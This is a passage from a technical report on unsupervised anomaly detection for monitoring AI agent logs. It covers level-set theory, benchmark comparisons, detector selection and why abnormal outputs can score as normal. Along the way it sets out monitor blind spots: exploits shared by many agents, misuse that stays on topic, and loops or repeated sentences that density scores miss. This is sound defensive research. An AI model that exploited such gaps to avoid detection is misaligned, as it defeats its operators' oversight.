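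What the operator would really like to know is how far the accepted region differs from the true level set. Let D(f) be the probability under μ of the region where they disagree. Nobody can compute D(f), because the true level set is unknown, and Steinwart and colleagues strongly believe that no method can estimate it from normal test records with guaranteed accuracy. Their Theorem 4 justifies using R instead. If R* is the lowest possible weighted error, and if the points where h equals ρ exactly have zero probability under μ, then for any sequence of detectors f_1, f_2, …

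D(f_n) → 0 if and only if R(f_n) → R*

So a method that approaches the lowest weighted error also approaches the correct region.

The theorem doesn't specify how closely the two quantities track each other. That depends on how much of the space has a density near the level. Mistakes at points where h is close to ρ add almost nothing to the weighted error, so a detector could be wrong about a large area of such points and still have an error close to R*. Steinwart and colleagues describe this with an exponent q, defined by the condition that for small t

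μ({x : |h(x) − ρ| ≤ t}) ≤ C tʸ, with y = q

A larger q means that less of the space lies near the level. They then show that, for some constant c,

D(f) ≤ c (R(f) − R*)^(q/(1+q))

When the density crosses the level at a steady slope, q is 1 and the exponent is 1/2, so reducing the excess error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on D(f) by only a factor of 10. If the density jumps over the level, so that no points have a density near it, q is infinite and the bound shrinks in proportion to the excess error. In the Gaussian example, the longer interval has an excess error of only 0.004, but it differs from the correct interval on 0.029 of the reference distribution.

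Steinwart and colleagues used these results to build a support vector machine that separates normal records from artificial ones. They proved that it is universally consistent. If the records lie in a bounded region and the kernel and settings are suitable, its weighted error approaches R* for any distribution of normal behaviour that has a density relative to μ.

They tested the new method against a one-class support vector machine, a single fitted Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. Two of the datasets were synthetic, with ten features and a roughly Gaussian shape, so the Gaussian methods naturally did best on them. The new method came next at most values of ρ. The one-class support vector machine was clearly worse than the others at low values of ρ, which correspond to rare anomalies. The third dataset contained 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, summarised hourly in 12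 features such as the number of sessions and the number of distinct destination addresses. On this dataset, the new method and the mixture of Gaussians were nearly equal, and both were much better than the one-class support vector machine and the single Gaussian at nearly all values of ρ.

The comparison favours methods that fit tightly relative to a uniform distribution, which the one-class support vector machine does not use. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledged that their choice might penalise it. The traffic data also had no labelled intrusions, so the test measured how closely each detector enclosed ordinary traffic, not how many attacks it would catch. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) also found two-class methods with artificial points more reliable than the one-class method, but they too were judging how well each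 method estimated minimum volume sets.

### How dimension slows learning

Consistency means that the error eventually disappears, but an operator needs to know how much data this takes. That depends mainly on how complicated the region may be.

If the operator restricts the search to simple shapes, the requirements are moderate. Scott and Nowak analyse a rule that takes, from a fixed class of shapes, the smallest one that contains at least a fraction 1 − α − ε of the training records. The tolerance ε is

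ε = √(32 (V ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n)

where V is now the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen shape has a false positive rate of at most α + 2ε and is no larger than the smallest shape in the class that holds a fraction 1 − α of normal behaviour. This was the first such guarantee for finite samples, according to Scott and Nowak, and it requires no assumptions about P0 except that the records are independent draws from it.

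Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, and the formula requires about 400,000 records to make 2ε equal to 0.1 with 95% confidence. Balls in 100 dimensions have a VC dimension of 101 and require about 22 million. Far fewer records are usually enough, because the guarantee covers every possible distribution, including the worst case. The requirement grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, which is manageable. But the guarantee is of little use for the very low false positive rates needed for agent logs. With a million records, 2ε is still about 0.065 for intervals, hundreds of times the 0.0001 in the earlier example.

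A ball may be a poor description of normal behaviour. If an agent writes code on some days and answers customers' questions on others, the smallest ball around both kinds of record includes the empty space between them. Scott and Nowak prove that a rule of this kind becomes universally consistent if the class of shapes grows in a controlled way with the number of records. No single class of finite VC dimension can achieve this, because it cannot match the shape of every distribution. They also warn that their algorithms are practical only in low dimensions.

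For regions of flexible shape, the number of records needed increases exponentially with the dimension. Rigollet and Vert study plug-in methods under two conditions. The density must be smooth near the cut-off, with a smoothness of β, and it must not linger near the cut-off, which they express with an exponent γ that plays the same part as q above. For n records with d features, the volume of the region where the estimated and true level sets disagree is then at most a constant times

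(n / log n)^(−γβ/(2β + d))

They also prove a matching lower bound for γβ ≤ 1, so in that range no method, plug-in or direct, can guarantee a faster rate for all densities that meet the conditions.

Setting β = 1 and γ = 1 roughly describes a density that changes at a limited rate and crosses the cut-off at a steady slope. In that case, ignoring the logarithm, halving the volume of disagreement takes 2^(d+2) times as many records with d features. The factor is 8 with one feature and 4,096 with ten. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of features, and with 100 the factor is already about 5 × 10³⁰.

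Counting weighted errors instead of volume reduces the problem but does not solve it. The rate's exponent becomes (1 + γ)β/(2β + d), so with 100 features an operator would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many records to halve the excess error. *Density Level Detection is Classification*, a shorter paper by Steinwart, Hush and Scovel on the same method, does not avoid the problem either. The exponent in its rates for their support vector machine does not contain the number of features, but the theorem's condition does. This condition limits how much probability there can be near the boundary and becomes stricter as features are added. For a smooth boundary, a uniform reference distribution and a density that crosses the level at a steady slope, it gives an exponent of nearly 2/(d + 4). Rigollet and Vert's corresponding exponent is 2/(d + 2), which is almost the same when d is large.

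The one-class support vector machine has a weaker guarantee. Scott and Nowak report that Vert and Vert proved it is a consistent estimator of a density level set, but consistency alone doesn't limit how many records are needed.

High dimensions are difficult because neighbourhoods in them are either almost empty or not local. Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1, and that normal records fill a central cube with sides of length 0.5. This cube takes up half the space with one feature, 1/1,024 of it with ten, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, with 100. A cube that holds just 1% of the volume in 100 dimensions must have sides of length 0.955, so it spans almost the full range of every feature.

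This makes artificial records much less useful. In the synthetic tests with ten features, Steinwart and colleagues trained on 2,000 artificial records, of which about two would fall inside a cube with sides of length 0.5. With 100 features, even a million artificial records would almost certainly all fall outside a cube with sides of that length. They would probably also all fall outside a cube with sides of length 0.8, whose volume is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A classifier that accepted this larger cube would therefore make no errors on the training data, although its accepted region would be more than 10²⁰ times too large. Testing it on another million artificial records would not reveal the mistake.

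Real records may be easier to handle than these calculations suggest. The lower bound describes the hardest densities that satisfy the conditions, and an embedding with 1,000 features may vary mostly along a few directions. If the records lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, they have no density in the full space and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Experiments are needed to show whether agent logs have such a simple structure, and the theory can't confirm that a detector has found it.

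### The hidden assumption about abnormal records

Even perfect knowledge of P0 would not settle which records to flag. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, derive the reason from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of statistical tests. Among all detectors with a false positive rate of α, the one with the highest detection rate flags the records with the largest density ratio

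p1(x) / p0(x)

When p1(x) is constant, ranking records by how small p0(x) is gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio p1(x)/p0(x). Flagging records whose density under normal behaviour is below a threshold is therefore optimal when abnormal records are uniformly distributed over the support of P0. How abnormal records are distributed outside the support doesn't matter, because flagging records there causes no false alarms.

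Blanchard and colleagues say that most work on novelty detection implicitly makes this assumption. They warn that level-set methods can do "arbitrarily poorly" when P1 is far from uniform and overlaps substantially with P0. Suppose, as an extreme example, that normal records follow the standard Gaussian and all abnormal records lie between −0.0001 and 0.0001. Flagging that interval would catch every abnormal record with a false positive rate of only 0.00008. But a level-set detector treats values near 0 as the most normal, so it would miss every abnormal record even if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 99% of normal ones. A loophole shared by many agents could cause a milder version of this problem in an agent log.

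The assumption can also lower the detection rate when abnormal records are unusual in every sense. Suppose abnormal values of a single feature follow a Gaussian with mean 3 instead of 0. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that flags only high values catches 91% of them, and the level-set detector, which also flags low values, catches 85%. If the records also contain 99 independent Gaussian features that are the same in normal and abnormal records, the smallest region that holds 95% of normal records is a ball in 100 dimensions, and the level-set detector's detection rate falls to about 16%. A detector that used only the informative feature would still catch 91%. The level-set detector misses most abnormal records, even though it has the exact distribution of normal behaviour, because it treats deviations in every direction equally.

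The uniform assumption can be defended on the grounds that an operator with only normal records has to assume something about abnormal ones. Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate but flag different regions. If all abnormal records lie where only one detector flags, that detector catches all of them and the other catches none. The normal log is the same whichever detector that is, so it cannot show which is better. Blanchard and colleagues accept this argument when there is no data on P1, and they treat uniformity as the standard choice in the absence of other knowledge. They object to relying on it when an unlabelled sample that contains some abnormal records is also available.

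The operator can also choose a μ that is not uniform. Steinwart and colleagues point out that μ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly, and both are the operator's choice. Their classifier ranks records by p0(x)/m(x), which is the optimal ranking if abnormal records follow μ. An operator who expects a certain kind of trouble can therefore draw artificial records that resemble it. For an agent, these could be correct trajectories with steps removed, reordered or copied from other tasks, much like the altered trajectories in *TrajAD*. Such records are also closer to normal behaviour than uniform ones, so fewer of them are wasted on regions that contain no real records.

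A more specific reference distribution is also riskier. If some part of the space contains neither normal nor artificial records, the training data does not determine how the classifier treats that part, and a new kind of anomaly there may pass as normal. A uniform μ over the whole space avoids this gap in principle, but with 100 features no realistic number of artificial records can fill the space. Steinwart and colleagues caution that artificial samples drawn by other rules of thumb may lead to poor detectors.

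They also show that, to classify the records of an unlabelled log as accurately as possible, an operator would have to use P1 as the reference distribution and set the level at ρ = 2π, where π is the abnormal share. A record falls below this level exactly when it is more likely to be abnormal than normal. With one abnormal trajectory in 10,000, ρ would be 0.0002. An operator with only normal logs has to guess both P1 and π.

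## Which detectors work best in comparative tests?

No detector has performed best on every kind of data in the large published comparisons. Each assumes that abnormal records differ from normal ones in a particular way, and it does well where that assumption holds. For text, distance to the nearest normal records is a simple score that works well, and the choice of embedding usually matters more than the choice of detector. These results may not apply well to agent logs, because the tests contained far more anomalies than agent logs do, and many of those anomalies were ordinary texts on another topic.

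### How the main detectors compute a score

The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in 2008, doesn't draw a boundary around normal records as the one-class support vector machine does. It separates records from one another with random splits. To build one tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of m records, picks a feature at random and splits the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It splits each part again in the same way until every record is alone. A record that lies far from the others is usually alone after a few splits. If h(x) is the number of splits needed to isolate record x, and E[h(x)] is its average over many trees, then

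score(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(m))

c(m) = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1)) − 2(m − 1)/m

Here c(m) is the expected path length in a random tree with m records. A score near 1 means x is very easy to isolate, and a score below 0.5 is ordinary.

Suppose an isolation forest is given four trajectories with 10, 11, 12 and 20 tool calls. The first split is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20, so it has an 80% chance of falling between 12 and 20 and isolating the longest trajectory immediately. Over all possible trees, the average path length is 1.21 for the trajectory with 20 calls and 2.89 for the one with 11. Since c(4), the path length used to normalise scores for four points, is 2.17, their anomaly scores are 0.68 and 0.40.

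Random splits work less well when most features are irrelevant. In a sample of 256 records, the average path has about ten splits. If each record has 1,000 features and only one reveals the anomaly, a path of ten splits has about a 1% chance of using that feature.

Nearest-neighbour detection (KNN, for "k nearest neighbours") scores each record by its distance r to the k-th nearest training record, without building trees or training a model. With n training records and d features, the density around a record is roughly proportional to k/(n rᵈ), so ranking records by r also ranks them by estimated density. The operator has to store the training records and search them each time a new record arrives.

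KNN applies the same yardstick everywhere, which causes trouble when some normal behaviour is much more uniform than the rest. Suppose that an agent's refund trajectories lie about 0.1 apart and its coding trajectories about 5 apart. A trajectory at a distance of 1 from all the refunds is very odd for a refund, but KNN ranks it as more normal than most of the coding work. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing each record with its own neighbours:

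LOF(x) = average density around the k nearest neighbours of x / density around x

The density around a record is the inverse of its average distance to its neighbours, with an adjustment that stops tiny distances from dominating. The odd refund gets an LOF of about 10, while ordinary refunds and ordinary coding trajectories both get about 1.

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder f compresses a record into fewer numbers, and the decoder g tries to rebuild the record from them. After training on normal records, the reconstruction error serves as the score:

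score(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

If two features are always equal in normal records, an autoencoder can store just their average and output it twice. It then rebuilds the record (3, 3) exactly but turns (3, −3) into (0, 0), a squared error of 18. It also rebuilds (300, 300) exactly, even if no normal record is anywhere near that, so a low error doesn't guarantee that a record is normal.

Deep SVDD is a neural version of support vector data description, the method that encloses normal records in a ball. A network φ with weights W maps each record to a new vector, and training pulls the vectors of normal records towards a fixed centre a:

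minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i; W) − a‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_l‖²

The second sum runs over the network's layers and keeps their weights small. A new record's score is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − a‖². The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) describes a variant that also learns a radius and, like the one-class support vector machine, uses ν to limit the fraction of training records outside it.

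Nothing in this objective pushes any record away from the centre, so a network can make the first sum zero by mapping every input to a. Every record then scores 0, whether or not it is normal. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the simplest case. If all the weights are zero, the output is the same constant for every input, and if a equals that constant, the loss is as low as possible. Bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input, make this even easier because the network can use them to produce any centre.

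Designers therefore choose a centre that zero weights don't produce, leave out bias terms and avoid certain activation functions. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) removes the restrictions on bias terms and activations by either injecting noise during training or penalising the network when its outputs within a batch become too similar. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among Deep SVDD's weaknesses, followed by its use of rough estimates rather than optimal values for the centre and radius. Keeping the outputs of normal records apart prevents total collapse, but the network may still map abnormal records to the same region.

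### ADBench and its critics

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms, 14 of which used no labels, on 57 datasets from medicine, finance, network security and other fields. In the median dataset, 5% of records were abnormal. Each algorithm trained with its default settings on 70% of the records, including anomalies, and was evaluated mainly by its AUC on the other 30%. None of the 14 label-free detectors was statistically better than the rest. Deep SVDD and another neural method did worse than the simpler detectors, which Han and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training and tuning neural networks without labels.

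Detectors with similar average scores can perform very differently on a single dataset. On a set of web traffic records, the isolation forest had an AUC of 0.9996 and KNN had 0.03, which is far worse than guessing. On a dataset of letter images, KNN reached 0.86 and the isolation forest 0.61. KNN probably failed on the web traffic because the attacks were so similar that each had several near neighbours in the training data. An agent log could contain similar clusters of anomalies if many agents exploit the same loophole.

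Han and colleagues tested which detectors suit which kinds of anomaly by fitting statistical models to normal records and generating four kinds of artificial anomaly. LOF was best at finding local anomalies, which deviate from their immediate neighbourhood, and KNN was best at finding global ones, which lie far from all normal data. LOF did poorly on anomalies that formed clusters, where the one-class support vector machine was the best label-free detector. For every kind except clusters, the best label-free detector beat most of the methods that learned from some labelled anomalies. Knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can therefore be more useful than having a few labelled examples. This is harder to apply in practice, because the artificial anomalies matched textbook definitions and the mix of anomalies in a real log is unknown.

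A later paper, *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the benchmark by testing a deliberately trivial rule on it. The rule scores each record by the fraction of its features that fall below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. It ranked second of five detectors, slightly ahead of Deep SVDD and the one-class support vector machine, though no difference between it and the others was statistically significant. Yet the rule can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal records, because each of the anomaly's feature values is unremarkable on its own.

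Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MacrOData* that the anomalies in ADBench mostly look like Gaussian noise spread over all the features, which would explain why KNN and two modern methods compete for first place on it. A version of one modern method, which borrows its mathematics from image-generating diffusion models, ranks records exactly as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours does. The other was trained on artificial outliers drawn from the normal distribution with its variance inflated. All three methods should do well on anomalies of this kind. The evidence is indirect, because Ding and colleagues infer what the anomalies are like from which detectors succeed, but it fits the success of the trivial quantile rule.

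They also point out that the collection contains near-duplicate datasets, as well as some that almost every method solves and others on which almost every method is close to guessing. Their replacement has 2,446 datasets. The anomalies are real events such as fraud and faults in 790 of them and come from relabelled classes in 856, and the other 800 datasets are synthetic. More datasets make small differences between detectors easier to establish, but Röchner and colleagues object that the datasets' descriptions still don't reflect realistic uses. They would rather compare detectors within groups of applications that share a data type, an anomaly type and a tolerance for false alarms.

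### Comparisons on text

Text is closer to the records of an AI system. Researchers usually apply an ordinary detector to embeddings from a language model. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined eight embedding models with eight detectors on six datasets of spam, fake news and offensive language. It left the anomalies, which made up between 2.9% and 4.5% of the texts, in the training data and measured performance by AUC.

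The results depended heavily on the task. The best combination reached 0.96 on email spam and 0.95 on false news about COVID-19, but only 0.64 on hate speech and 0.56 on offensive posts. When Cao and colleagues plotted the embeddings, spam formed its own compact clusters, while hateful and offensive texts were scattered among normal ones. KNN was part of the best combination on four of the six datasets. Detectors that look for extreme feature values did best on the two spam datasets. The figures for offensive posts are very uncertain because that dataset contains only 21 anomalies.

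Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested 12 detectors on 12 datasets, which they derived from eight existing collections. Seven detectors were conventional, three were neural and two were designed for text. Xiao and Fan paired the first ten with 33 embeddings, which came from 14 embedding models and several ways of combining the vectors of a text's individual tokens (words or parts of words). Between 12% and 62.5% of the test texts were abnormal. They measured both the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and they found that no detector led on every dataset. These are the average AUCs for the detectors described above:

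| Detector | Average over all embeddings | Average with the best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.747 | 0.897 |
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| LOF | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.701 | 0.850 |
| Isolation forest | 0.680 | 0.805 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that KNN performs best on average and that neural detectors have no advantage over conventional ones. The right-hand column supports this, but it uses the embedding that worked best for each detector on each dataset, which an operator can't identify without labelled anomalies. In the left-hand column, the autoencoder does slightly better than LOF and KNN. It is safer to conclude that these three are about equally good, and that Deep SVDD and the isolation forest are worse on embeddings.

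A language model can also judge the texts directly. Xiao and Fan gave two small models 100 normal texts as a reference and asked them to rate new texts in groups of ten. The average AUC was about 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for KNN and autoencoders on embeddings. But on two datasets in which the "anomalies" were negative film reviews, the better of the small models reached 0.73 and 0.82, while the embedding methods stayed below 0.56. The small models had seven or eight billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so their low average is weak evidence about current models.

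### How far the results carry over to agent logs

Anomalies are far more common in these benchmarks than in the running example, where one trajectory in 10,000 (0.01%) is abnormal. The median share of anomalies is 5% in ADBench, and the shares are about 3% to 4.5% in TAD-Bench and at least 12% in Text-ADBench. In one Text-ADBench test set, most of the texts are labelled as anomalies.

The difference in shares doesn't affect the AUCs, but a detector with a high AUC can still catch few anomalies at a very low false positive rate. If scores are Gaussian, as in the earlier example, a detector with an AUC of 0.907 catches only 3% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 0.0001. On a million trajectories a day, that gives about 3 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Even an AUC of 0.999, which KNN reached on one of the easiest text datasets, would give a detection rate of 74% and a precision of 43%.

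Most of these tests couldn't have measured such low false positive rates. The datasets in TAD-Bench have between 620 and 4,825 normal texts, so one false alarm gives a rate of at least 0.0002. One ADBench dataset, of email server traffic, has close to the right share of anomalies, with 30 in 95,156 records. But Han and colleagues cut every large dataset down to 10,000 records to save computing time. A proportional sample would contain about three anomalies, with about one in the test portion.

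A more serious problem is that only one of the 12 datasets in Text-ADBench, a set of text messages where the anomalies are spam, has anomalies that an operator would plausibly want to catch. In eight of the datasets, an anomaly is a text on another subject. One dataset treats abstracts of psychology papers as normal and abstracts from computer science, medicine and four other fields as abnormal. In another, the normal texts are the emails of two employees of the energy company Enron, and the anomalies are emails from other people's accounts. TAD-Bench is more realistic in this respect, and detectors do much worse on its hate speech and offensive posts.

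Embeddings often make a change of subject easy to detect. When the normal texts were encyclopedia entries from a single category, KNN with the best embedding separated them from entries in other categories with an AUC of 0.98 or more. The best AUC for KNN was 0.75 when the normal texts came from 19 different newsgroups and the anomalies were for-sale notices, and 0.73 when the two groups were positive and negative reviews on the same film website. A general-purpose agent's log resembles these harder cases because its normal records are diverse, and an agent that misuses a customer database may still be writing about its assigned subject.

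### The representation first, then the detector

The text results suggest that an operator should put more effort into the embedding than into the detector. On text-message spam, Xiao and Fan's AUC, averaged over detectors, ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 depending on the embedding. The lowest score came from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and the highest came from a fine-tuned language model's embedding. Averaged over embeddings, AUC ranged only from 0.60 with the worst detector to 0.82 with the best. Their tables show the same pattern on 11 of the 12 datasets. Part of the difference arises because they tried 33 embeddings and only ten detectors, and a larger set tends to have a wider range.

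This is also to be expected, because if misbehaviour and normal behaviour have the same embedding, any detector that uses the embedding must give them the same score. The film reviews come close to this case. On one of the two review datasets, the average over detectors was between 0.44 and 0.56 for every embedding, whereas a language model that read the reviews could tell the normal ones from the anomalous ones fairly well.

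No single embedding was best everywhere, but the top two results on every dataset came from embeddings computed by large language models rather than from GloVe or the older model BERT. Fine-tuning with labelled text pairs helped, even though the labels were unrelated to anomalies. The final token's vector usually worked better than an average over all tokens, which is consistent with Advani's warning that averages dilute unusual steps. A larger model is not always necessary, since a small embedding model did about as well as much larger ones in Cao and colleagues' tests on email spam.

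Representing an agent's behaviour also involves choosing what to embed, such as the final message, the whole trajectory, or each action together with the task. The text benchmarks don't compare these choices, so the advice drawn from them to start with the representation applies better to agents than their ranking of particular embeddings does.

### Choosing a detector without labelled anomalies

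Without labelled anomalies, an operator can't measure which algorithm or settings work best. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites experiments in which changing the number of neighbours altered LOF's performance by a factor of ten, and changing the settings of a type of autoencoder altered its performance by a factor of 37. The operator therefore can't expect to reproduce the results of a published comparison that tunes each detector on labelled test data.

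Some methods for selecting a detector use only the unlabelled records and the scores that the candidate detectors give them. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven of these methods on 39 detection tasks. The 297 candidates were eight detectors with various settings. None of the seven was useful in practice, because the candidates they picked were only about as good as a single strong detector with random settings.

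*A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper on faulty sounds in electric cars, describes two selection rules that illustrate the reasons. The first picks the model that reconstructs held-out normal records most accurately, but an autoencoder that copies its input would pass this test perfectly and have no error on abnormal records either. The second picks the most central model, whose output agrees best with the other candidates' outputs. This works if most candidates are good and their mistakes differ, but if most use an embedding that hides the anomaly, the rule favours a model that also misses it. The problem is still unsolved, according to *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026).

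Another approach, meta-learning, records how each detector performed on many labelled datasets and recommends one that did well on datasets similar to the new, unlabelled one. This is promising when similar datasets exist, and it is one reason Ding and colleagues built such a large collection. However, results on medical records and psychology abstracts are a poor guide to choosing a detector for agent logs.

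Xiao and Fan propose a faster way to compare embeddings and detectors. They noticed that the AUCs of different embeddings and detectors on one dataset follow a simple pattern, so half of them are enough to predict the rest. The average error of these predictions was 7% or less on each of their datasets. On the newsgroup data, the prediction took about two seconds, while running the detectors took 85 minutes. The method still requires labelled anomalies, because they are needed to compute the first half of the AUCs.

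That leaves the operator with artificial tests and their own judgement about which anomalies to expect. Röchner and colleagues recommend using that judgement, and the ADBench experiments on types of anomaly support this. KNN is a reasonable default for isolated trajectories that resemble nothing in the normal log. LOF is better if some of the agent's work is very uniform and small departures from it matter. If the main worry is an exploit that many agents share, as in the Hugging Face attack, it is safer to train on older logs, because the offending trajectories then can't be one another's neighbours.

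For an artificial test, the operator can plant abnormal trajectories among held-out normal ones, for example by altering correct trajectories as in *TrajAD*, and compare the candidates' detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.0001. This selects the detector that is best at finding the planted kinds of anomaly, which may not be the best at finding others. The operator can reduce that risk by planting several very different kinds and preferring a candidate that does tolerably on all of them to one that excels on a single kind. The highest score among dozens of candidates will also be partly due to luck, so the chosen detector's detection rate should be measured on a second set of planted trajectories that were not used to choose it.

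## Why can an abnormal output receive a normal score?

A detector can give an abnormal output a normal score because it has too few normal records to estimate P0 well. A larger log would help. But a detector that uses the exact P0 can make the same error, because a record's density depends on how the operator chose to represent it, and because the densest region can contain almost no normal records.

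### The same records in a different representation

Suppose that each record is a single number X, the fraction of its time limit that an agent used, and that normal records have density 2x between 0 and 1. A detector that scores runs by this density ranks the shortest runs as the most anomalous. If the operator had recorded X² instead, the density would be 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the detector could not rank the runs at all. If the operator had recorded Z = X⁴, the density would be ½z^(−1/2), which is highest near 0, so the detector would rank the shortest runs as the most normal and the longest as the most anomalous.

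At a 5% false positive rate, the detector that uses X flags runs that took less than 22% of the time limit, while the detector that uses X⁴ flags runs that took more than 97% of it. Both use the same information, since taking the fourth root of X⁴ gives X.

The ranking changes because the new scale squeezes some records together and spreads others apart. For an invertible change of representation f,

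p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |J(x)|

where J(x), the Jacobian determinant, is the factor by which f expands volume near x. For the fourth power it is 4x³. At x = 0.1 this is 0.004, so the density rises from 0.2 to 50. At x = 0.9 it is 2.9, and the density falls from 1.8 to 0.6.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) argues that an ideal detector with unlimited data should flag the same records in any two representations that hold the same information. Detectors based on density don't meet this requirement, because changing the representation can change the densities almost without limit. The paper proves that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible transformation that alters only one feature can give every record a density equal to its score. Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance, for example by converting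 records to a standard Gaussian, doesn't prevent the problem. With two or more features, some transformation swaps the densities of any two chosen records and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

These transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. They also give a less contrived example, an image in which nearly every pixel is some shade of black and about one in a thousand is white. A person would notice the white pixels, but they occupy such a small region of colour space that their density equals that of the black ones. A perfect density model therefore flags a particular dark grey instead. A strange sentence that a model repeats word for word in one output per thousand could escape detection in the same way.

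Distance-based detectors are also sensitive to the representation. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) embedded 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones and scored each by its distance from the average safe text. Ordinary distance gave an AUC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which first rescales the embeddings so that safe texts vary equally in every direction, gave 0.944.

Some researchers attribute these misses to estimation errors instead. They argue that if abnormal records lie entirely outside the support of P0, a perfect model gives them zero density in every representation, so any miss must come from an error in the estimated model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise makes the supports overlap, and that nobody knows whether real anomalies lie outside the support. Their reply is convincing for agents because a language model normally gives every possible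 text a nonzero probability.

Density ratios avoid this problem because the Jacobian cancels. Suppose abnormal runs are uniform in X, so the ratio p1(x)/p0(x) is 1/(2x). In terms of z = x⁴, the abnormal density becomes ¼z^(−3/4) and the ratio is ½z^(−1/4), which again equals 1/(2x). The operator still has to choose p1, however. Scoring by density alone amounts to choosing a uniform p1. A distribution that is uniform in X is not uniform in X⁴, so choosing a representation for density scoring also means guessing what abnormal runs look like.

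### The most probable record is not a typical one

If an agent takes 100 independent steps, each a read with probability 0.6 or a write with probability 0.4, the single most probable trajectory is 100 reads in a row. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular trajectory with 60 reads and 40 writes. But its probability is only 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so a normal agent would practically never produce it. Trajectories with roughly 60 reads make up most of the log because there are so many of them, about 1.4 × 10²⁸ with exactly 60. An agent stuck in a loop, reading the same file 100 times, would therefore get the lowest possible anomaly score under −log p0(x).

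Gaussian distributions behave the same way. A standard Gaussian with d features is densest at the centre, but nearly all records lie about √d away from it. For 1,000 features, this distance is about 32, and the density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at that distance. Ganguly and colleagues found a similar shell in their embeddings of safe text. The smallest region that holds 95% of a Gaussian includes the centre because the centre adds almost no volume, which is a poor reason to trust a record found there.

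The typical set consists of the records whose −log p is close to its average, which is the entropy H. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test. For a batch of M records, where M can be 1, it raises an alarm if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

The test estimates H from the training records and sets ε by resampling normal records kept out of training. It flags records that are either too probable or too improbable. In the example, −log p averages 67 for normal trajectories, with a standard deviation of 2. The loop of 100 reads has a −log p of 51, which is eight standard deviations below the average, so the test flags it.

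The typicality test misses any abnormal behaviour whose log-probability is ordinary. Sixty reads followed by forty writes is a peculiar trajectory, but this model gives it the same probability as any other ordering of those actions. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test fails when the typical set of the abnormal distribution lies inside the model's own. They add that this is more likely when the model's entropy is high, as it would be for an agent that does many kinds of work. The test also depends on how the data are represented. If the operator records X² in the earlier example, every run has the same density and passes.

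### The lesson from image models

These problems became widely known in 2019 through image models. Nalisnick and colleagues had found that Glow, a model that can compute the probability density of an image, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the images of frogs, ships and trucks it was trained on. Yet when they sampled images from the model, none looked like house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it never generated either. The failure affected several families of models, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

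One explanation, given in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), is that the unfamiliar images are simpler. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes a more specific version, in which the unfamiliar images have the same average as the training images but vary less. Even a perfect model can fail in this case. If normal records follow a standard Gaussian with 100 features, abnormal records with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 in each feature have a −log p that is 37.5 lower on average, so they are scored as more normal than the normal records.

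Other researchers blamed the models. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, questioned the common assumption that the model's hidden variables follow a single Gaussian. Replacing it with a mixture lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar images for two pairs of datasets, including the house numbers. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, replied in effect that the fault may lie in the test rather than the model, since a different test on the same kind of model worked. Both explanations can be true. Better models fix some cases, but the Gaussian example shows that likelihood alone is not a safe score, however good the model is.

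### Log-probability as a score for text

A language model computes the probability of a text one token at a time, so the score is a sum:

−log p(x) = Σ −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

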